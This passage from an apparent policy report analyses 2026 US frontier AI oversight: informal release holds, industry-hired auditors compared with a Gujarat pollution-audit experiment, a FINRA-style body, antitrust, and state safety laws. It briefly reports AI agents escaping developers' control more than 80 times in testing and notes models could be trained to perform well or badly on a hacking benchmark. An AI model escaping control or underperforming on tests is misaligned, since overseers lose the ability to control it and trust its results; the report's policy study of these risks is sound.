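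Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime", and considers it more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The two men disagree about how much regulation there should be, so their agreement on this description is stronger evidence for it, though the description still needs to be checked against the events.

GPT-5.6 fits the description best. The government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch, and OpenAI complied, though it disliked the request. It released the model publicly two days after officials cleared it. That OpenAI needed a "green light" suggests it did not feel free to release the model without one.

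The evidence that Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI's behavior is weaker. Axios' source said that OpenAI began working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the letter to Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also had other reasons to want good relations with officials, including its contract with the Pentagon for classified work. Conner is probably right that the company took note of Anthropic's experience, but nobody can say how differently it would have behaved without it.

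Anthropic's case only partly resembles licensing. The company released Fable 5 without a license or any order to wait. The government had helped test the safeguards, but that didn't protect Anthropic when Commerce changed its position three days later. Anthropic was as exposed to government action as a licensed company, but it lacked the security of a license, which the government normally can't withdraw without giving grounds.

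The known interventions also cover only two developers and a handful of models, and open models are exempt. The public record shows a review of Astra but no government hold. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair name for how officials treated GPT-5.6 in June and July. It goes too far as a name for the whole arrangement since then, because no company is known to have tested the arrangement by refusing a request and releasing its model anyway. Until one does, developers have to guess how the government would respond, and the letter of June 12 gives them reason to be cautious.

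### The case for discretion

The administration has said little in its own defense. Officials describe the framework as voluntary and their dealings with companies as collaboration. The fullest explanation came from Axios' unnamed source, who said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. The source said this was now normal for "models of that caliber". In the June 26 letter to Anthropic, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations and a shared commitment to develop protocols for security assessments.

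Officials have a better defense than the one they have offered. A model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system could do a great deal of damage in the weeks an agency needs to write a rule. Officials may be unable to explain their actions without describing the technique they want to suppress. Congress has given them no power designed for this purpose, so they used the powers they had. Mayer Brown's lawyers, despite their doubts about the law, accept that public information about the models gave some basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence. Conner also allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

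Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It objected that officials had acted outside a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. The disagreement is over what officials owe a company and the public once they have acted.

Urgency can justify delaying an explanation, but the government should still give one eventually. Just Security's analysis suggests that Commerce could have kept the jailbreak secret while disclosing the kind of threat, the steps that would resolve it, and whether other companies' models might face the same treatment. Without stated reasons, observers couldn't tell whether the decision was based on security or a grudge, because the Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had labeled the company a supply chain risk.

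The emergency argument is also a weak defense of the August framework, which officials had two months to write. One Semafor columnist offered a milder excuse, comparing frontier models to the airplanes of the 1920s and arguing that the government isn't hiding a method for judging them because it doesn't have one: "there isn't a ball to hide yet." That may well be true, and it would explain why the key terms were undefined. It would also mean that companies were waiting for a judgment nobody yet knew how to make.

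### Comparison with a license under published rules

Hassett's comparison with drugs helps show how different the events of 2026 look from FDA approval. A drug company can read the rules before it applies, gets written reasons if the FDA turns it down, and can challenge the refusal in court.

| | License under published rules | Export controls on Anthropic | Staged release of GPT-5.6 | June order and August framework |
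|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Anyone can read them in advance | Commerce published none | Officials published none | Classified benchmark; key terms reportedly undefined |
| Deadline | The rules set one, or a target | None; the controls lasted 18 days | None; the public waited 13 days | Up to 30 days of access before partners get the model; no limit after that |
| Reasons | The agency gives them in writing | Some verbal evidence, according to Anthropic | Only general security concerns, through an unnamed source | The order doesn't require any |
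| Appeal | To the agency, then a court | A customer sued | OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no decision to appeal | The order creates no right that a company can enforce |

The informal arrangement is faster. GPT-5.6 reached the public in less than two weeks, while drug approvals usually take many months, and a slow licensing office could harm a company more than Lutnick's negotiations did. But OpenAI couldn't have known in June that the wait would be short, and Altman could only hope for a release a "couple of weeks later".

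Some secrecy would make sense even under a formal system, because developers who knew the tasks in a hacking benchmark could train their models to do well or badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding who has to take the test. Tech Policy Press points out that export rules for computer hardware use public measures such as processor speed. It suggests doing the same for models, with a public threshold for computing power or capability and a classified test for models that cross it, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

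The government could also require a review without requiring a license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The deadline would give companies the certainty they lacked in June, but developers could release models unexamined if CAISI didn't have enough staff and equipment to keep up.

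## Outside auditors: who hires them and who supervises them

An outside auditor can examine a whole company, including models it never releases and precautions it is supposed to maintain between releases, while a government review before release examines one model for a few weeks. The six companies that signed the Accord have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. How reliable these auditors are will depend on what they can see and whether a company can replace one it dislikes.

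### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed design in which outside experts would use a developer's confidential information to check whether its safety claims are true. They would also judge the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the 48 authors work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea but also know the obstacles firsthand.

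Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by a model, theft of the model or of users' data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the company's models, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters show why that breadth matters. An outside tester using the public version of Claude would probably have found the filters working, because the gap affected conversations with contractors. An auditor with a record of every route to the model and the filters that ran on each could have noticed that one route had none.

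Auditors need records of how the company trained its models and divided its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, interviews with staff, and sometimes access to the model's internals. Companies have good reasons to guard this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive parts on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

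Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the highest level reached today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to move soon to level 2, where auditors see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a company determined to fool its auditor could probably do so for now.

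Even when a company is honest and open, an audit can't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor can confirm that filters were running or that managers followed their own procedure, but the acceptable level of risk is a matter of judgment. METR saw Anthropic's private figures on automated research and still could conclude only that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models. They would have auditors certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model at one moment soon goes out of date.

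An audit also needs a standard. If the company wrote a lax one, its auditor can truthfully report that it met it.

### The Accord: companies hire their own

The Accord's text fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

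1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
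4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the internal teams and the auditors, receives their reports, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and promised to carry them out either way.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company on a day when Sam Altman was giving a keynote at a company event. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft lets CAISI test its models. No foreign developer signed either.

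Trump praised "tremendous self-policing", an accurate description because each company sets its own controls and hires the people who check them. Basu reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the Accord as a finished job, while Amodei called it only "a start".

The text had no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. The table follows the list in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

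| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

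These dates are in an awkward order, because a company must have an auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The company could ask the auditor to help write them, but the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

The scope of the audit is also unclear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work. The White House statement of December 3, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which could mean little more than running tests on a model. Under that reading, a company that already invites outside evaluators might need only a new contract for the same work. Neither the Accord nor the statement gives the auditor a right of access to any particular document, model or employee.

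As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published terms also don't require a company to release the findings, even in summary, or to tell the government about them. Missing a date carries no penalty. A company that lied about having an auditor might face a case for deceiving consumers, but one that openly dropped out would break no law.

The fourth layer is modeled on corporate accounting. In 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required listed companies to have a committee of independent directors that hires the financial auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The Accord's committee also oversees the auditors, but the text doesn't specify who in the company picks them. Independent directors may also be a weaker check on management at a company with a dominant shareholder. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta,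 so he can replace its directors.

The Accord doesn't define an "independent" auditor either. The large accounting firms are obvious candidates, but they are also business partners of AI developers. PwC, for example, became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose such ties and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

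### Changing who pays: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on that point comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors. The auditors measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left about half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others, they made several changes at the same time. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings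 matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Based on repeat measurements, the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors chose convenient numbers and did not merely measure badly. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

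Plants with the reassigned auditors then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The result is directly relevant to the Accord because in Gujarat's old system, as under the Accord, the company being audited chose and paid its auditor. A frontier developer also has thresholds it would prefer to stay under, and its auditor has more room to give a convenient answer than someone reading a smoke meter. The remedy doesn't require more honest auditors, since auditors in Gujarat reported quite differently once they no longer risked losing a client by reporting truthfully.

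Some of the remedy would be hard to copy because auditors of frontier models often have no agreed measure. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions twice and compare both readings with a legal limit, but a second team of model auditors could reach a different conclusion without proving the first team wrong. Repeat checks would work best on factual matters, such as whether logs are complete or access controls are in place.

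Gujarat also had many firms that could do the work, while only a few organizations can assess a frontier model, and some of them already have ties to particular developers. Drawing auditors at random from three candidates, in a market of six clients, would weaken their incentive to please the companies they audit but not remove it, because they might still hope to win other work from those companies.

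The experiment also can't show which change had the most effect, because the same plants got all of them, so it would be risky to expect an 80% improvement from central payment alone. Finally, Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, whereas auditors under the Accord report to the company's own board. The plants in Gujarat presumably cleaned up because they expected somebody to act on the reports.

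### Verifiers with a government license

An independent verification organization (IVO) can lose its government license, which gives it a reason to report findings that a client won't like. Several of the bills before Congress use this licensing model, and California's SB 813 is the best-known state version.

Verification under SB 813 would be optional, and developers who chose it would get some protection in lawsuits. Thomas describes two related designs. In a "regulatory market", a developer would need a licensed auditor's approval before releasing a model. In "private governance", the government would certify several competing bodies, each of which would write rules for its members.

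The simplest way to fund a verifier is to charge the developer a fee, but this brings back the problem that Gujarat had. Suppose a developer asks three licensed verifiers how they would assess whether its model can help people make a biological weapon. One wants a long laboratory trial and the other two would accept a week of written tests, so the developer hires one of those two. Even without bribery or lying, the strict verifier loses the contract and learns that strict testing is bad for business.

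Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A lenient safety certificate could do similar harm. If it also protects the developer in court, people the model injures may be worse off than with no certificate.

Supporters of private governance answer that if a serious lapse by one member led the government to decertify the whole body, every member would lose its legal protection, so developers would want to join a body with strict rules and careful colleagues. Thomas objects that the scheme also allows small bodies for specialized uses, whose members would have few colleagues to pressure them. Decertification may also be hard to carry out. If only three verifiers can assess a frontier model, they will know that closing one would leave the government short of verifiers.

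Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, along with an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Clients still pay those firms, but the firms know that an inspector may review their audits. A licensing commission could go further and adopt the Gujarat method, choosing the verifier itself and paying it from a levy on all developers.

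A license alone doesn't give a verifier access to a developer's documents. In a voluntary scheme, if a developer refuses a request, the verifier can only withhold its certificate, and the developer can hire another verifier. The commission could partly solve this by requiring every verifier to ask for the same minimum access. Nguyen and colleagues observe that companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements and at their own discretion. They propose multi-year agreements that tie funding to access, including access to models used only inside the company, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

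Thomas argues that the public commission would have to develop and run tests itself to know whether verifiers are doing good work, and would end up repeating much of the verifiers' work. He thinks it makes more sense to have one body.

### A FINRA for AI

That body would be a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, which American brokerage firms have to join. The idea became prominent in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggests that industry provide most of the money and that the board include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would share models with the body for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, open or closed and from any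 country, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were great enough.

The proposal had wide support, even though it might lead to a ban on releasing untested models. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it. Altman and Musk both called it "thoughtful", and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want independent testing before release and a body that can limit access to models it considers too dangerous.

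Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, with the SEC as supervisor. Hassabis had told Axios he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. The Accord contains only a promise of regular meetings. In October, however, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, might still let industry leaders set up such an organization. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and knows FINRA well.

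Thomas's plan is stricter than Hassabis's because it is compulsory from the start. Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory body. Congress would also require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join the Forum. Each company would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors, and members' fees would let the Forum pay salaries that a government agency can't match.

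Unlike the Accord and SB 813, this plan makes membership compulsory. A developer can't shop for a lenient examiner because there is only one, and it can't gain time on its rivals by staying out. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because competitors might not match it, and a rule that binds every developer removes that reason in principle.

FINRA can also change its rules quickly. Minor changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes require public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. Under a similar system for AI, a new test for hacking ability could take effect immediately, while a minimum testing period before release would require public comment and approval.

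FINRA's record as an enforcer is less encouraging. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Although SLCG may be quick to see misconduct because it advises lawyers who bring securities cases, the gap between its count and FINRA's is wide.

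An AI body would also be much smaller. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000. The supervising agency could watch a dozen companies closely, and a fraud like Bernie Madoff's would be harder to hide. But a large AI company could have more influence over the body than any single brokerage has over FINRA. Google or OpenAI, for example, could threaten to withhold its best engineers from the technical committees. FINRA's public directors must outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because directors from outside the industry can develop conflicts of interest over time.

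They would divide the work instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe", developers would fund shared testing equipment, and research institutions with a public mission would carry out the evaluations. They also warn that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world, and some of its findings would be state secrets.

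Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary measures but told Kahn's readers that a clear route to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies meet them was missing. Without a date or trigger for moving to mandatory rules, the voluntary stage could last as long as the companies wanted.

### How much power Congress can give a private body

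The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan needs no new law, but the mandatory stage does. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate power to self-regulatory organizations. That authority concerns securities markets, so Congress would presumably have to extend it to AI before anyone could force an AI company to join such an organization.

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress also can't simply hand government power to an industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours that bound everyone else in the business. Four years later it upheld a revised law that let private boards propose coal prices while a federal commission made the decisions. In 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service.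 It allowed a private company to help run the fund because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions.

Thomas's plan follows this pattern by giving the agency final authority over rules and penalties. The difficulty is deciding when the agency must review a penalty. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have closed the firm at once, so a later victory would have been of little use to it.

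The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, so an AI body could perhaps still suspend a model for a few weeks on its own authority, though a permanent ban on a developer would probably have to wait for the agency. Congress could write that into the law from the start, and give the agency its own power to act within hours if a model is already doing damage.

### When safety talks become collusion

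A statutory body would also offer developers protection from antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that share a method for testing biological risk are probably not breaking the law. But if they agree to delay their next models by three months, they are limiting what customers can buy, and good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous.

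On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The claim looks hard to prove on the reported facts. Courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and similar statements by rivals are usually not enough. Companies may also lobby jointly for a law that would slow all of them down. But even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers nervous about the next meeting with competitors, including the regular meetings the companies promised in the Accord. White House approval would not by itself protect the companies. In a 1940 price-fixing case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that the tacit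 approval of federal officials gave no immunity.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, or safe harbor, for talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies would learn from guidance which talks the government considers harmless, but guidance would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September. An exemption that binds private plaintiffs has to rest on a statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defense. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.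 It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify.

Thomas would solve the problem through the self-regulatory organization, since Congress can authorize rivals to set common standards under an agency's supervision. But supervision has failed to prevent collusion before. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, but two finance professors, not that organization, exposed the pattern in 1994. The SEC responded by requiring more public representatives on the organization's board. An AI body with the power to coordinate a slowdown would also need outsiders on its board, because its members would profit from some delays that do nothing for safety.

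## State laws and the attempt to override them

Three states made binding rules for frontier developers while the White House bargained with companies and Congress passed no such rules. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The first parts of Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, take effect the same day.

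### Three similar laws

Lawmakers in New York and Illinois largely followed California. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws nearly identical. The details below come mainly from law firms' summaries of the laws by O'Melveny (California), DWT (New York) and Latham & Watkins (Illinois).

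| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Nearly the same as California |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report incidents | Similar, plus disclosures filed with the state | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit |
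| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Also requires incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcing office | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers, writes rules and has some enforcement powers | Attorney general |
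| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would take 0.2% of a year's revenue from a developer with $500 million, the minimum to count as "large", and a much smaller share from OpenAI or Google. The New York legislature's original bill set higher fines, up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the bill down, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

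SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including models the public never sees. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries could be useful, since many of the incidents of 2026 began inside the companies. But they are exempt from California's public records law, so only officials can tell whether they are useful.

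### Nobody judges the framework

All three laws require a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, but none gives an official the job of deciding whether the framework is good enough. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 found that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. For example, a company whose framework promised to test for biological danger with ten easy questions would be following it if it asked all ten.

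California's lawmakers had reasons for leaving this open. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writing rules too early may lock in the wrong precautions, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own precautions, and the government checks their claims.

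SB 53 is weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Lawmakers dropped the outside audit and also cut a provision that would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by rule, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

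Illinois restored the audit, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Under the Accord, by contrast, a company can keep its auditor's findings private. But under the Illinois law the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, and a ban on financial conflicts doesn't obviously cover the auditor's wish to be hired again the next year.

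The Illinois audit won't determine whether a framework is adequate, either. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says companies will be audited against "their own standards". New York may come closest to judging a framework's content, because its new office has broad power to write rules. The office could perhaps use that power to specify what a framework must contain, but the extent of the power will be unclear until the office tries.

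Of the five jobs of oversight, the states have fully taken over only incident reporting, and they define an incident narrowly. The company still sets the standard and runs the tests. Only Illinois requires outside verification, and that requirement does not take effect for another year. The states can fine a developer for breaking its commitments, but none of the three laws lets an official block a model's release.

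### Enforcement so far

California has announced no penalty under SB 53, and the other two laws are not yet in force. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported the first accusation in February. OpenAI had classed its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said the company released it without the safeguards it had promised for such models in its framework. OpenAI said the group had misinterpreted the framework's wording.

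The second accusation is easier to check. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a new framework in May to comply with the law. In it, the company said it would assign each new model a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of danger, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to its evaluations under an older framework. The Midas Project says that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

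OpenAI faced this accusation because it had made a specific promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that promised only to "consider" the risk of losing control would have been much harder to accuse. Unless officials insist on detail, the law gives cautious developers a reason to make their next frameworks vaguer.

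The largest incident of the year, the July break-in at Hugging Face, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The Institute for Law & AI points out that even when the state reporting laws apply, they require very little information. At an August legislative hearing on the hack, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

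In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI anyway. He served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general statutes, on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which depends on whether an incident was serious enough to report under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards.

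The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public page had listed 19 cases a month earlier. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that an official with a subpoena can learn things a company doesn't disclose voluntarily. Even so, Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. In a reply quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

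Other plaintiffs have turned to general law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, although Florida has no frontier law. Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition statute (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Private suits like this may matter more in California than elsewhere. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly bar private parties from suing under their frontier laws, while California's SB 53 has no express bar.

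### What California may do next

The summer's incidents changed some positions. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom has since signed SB 813, the scheme for licensing independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

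On November 18 Newsom's administration published recommendations that go much further, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release. Officials could order an emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Someone other than the company would decide what counts as adequate. Newsom leaves office in January, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

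### Three attempts at preemption

Congress can preempt state laws on a subject whether or not it puts federal rules in their place. The first attempt, a budget bill the House passed in May 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years while adding almost no federal rules. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and a late compromise would have shortened it to five years. The compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote is weaker evidence of support for frontier regulation than it looks, because Blackburn was worried about losing state laws that protect children and musicians, and no state had a frontier law in force at the time. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation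 May Serve as a Model* (2025) correctly predicted that other states might copy it.

After an attempt through the annual defense bill also failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The president can't preempt a state law by himself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is already invalid. One ground the order suggests is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

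States kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act "barely more than a week" later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026) and finished amending it in March. Illinois followed in July. The task force could still sue over any of the three laws, and the threat to broadband money may matter more to poorer states that have not yet legislated.

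The Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026, would have preempted state law for three years as part of a wider federal scheme. If Congress had passed it that summer and it had fully covered the states' frontier AI laws, it would have delayed New York's law by about two and a half years and the Illinois audits by about a year and a half. Congress hasn't passed it, and the newest bills leave stronger state laws in place.

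### One national product

The case for preemption starts from the fact that a company trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so one state's rule about training in effect applies nationwide. Voters in Ohio or Texas have no say over what California requires. Fifty legislatures could also produce fifty definitions of a frontier model, each with its own deadlines and auditors, and developers would reconcile them with money they could have spent on safety. States lack the classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that federal agencies have.

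Some Democrats have made the same argument as the industry and Trump. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024. One of them, Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face hack that he had no regrets, because "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level." Illinois applied the same logic within the state through SB 315, which bars its cities and counties from regulating AI.

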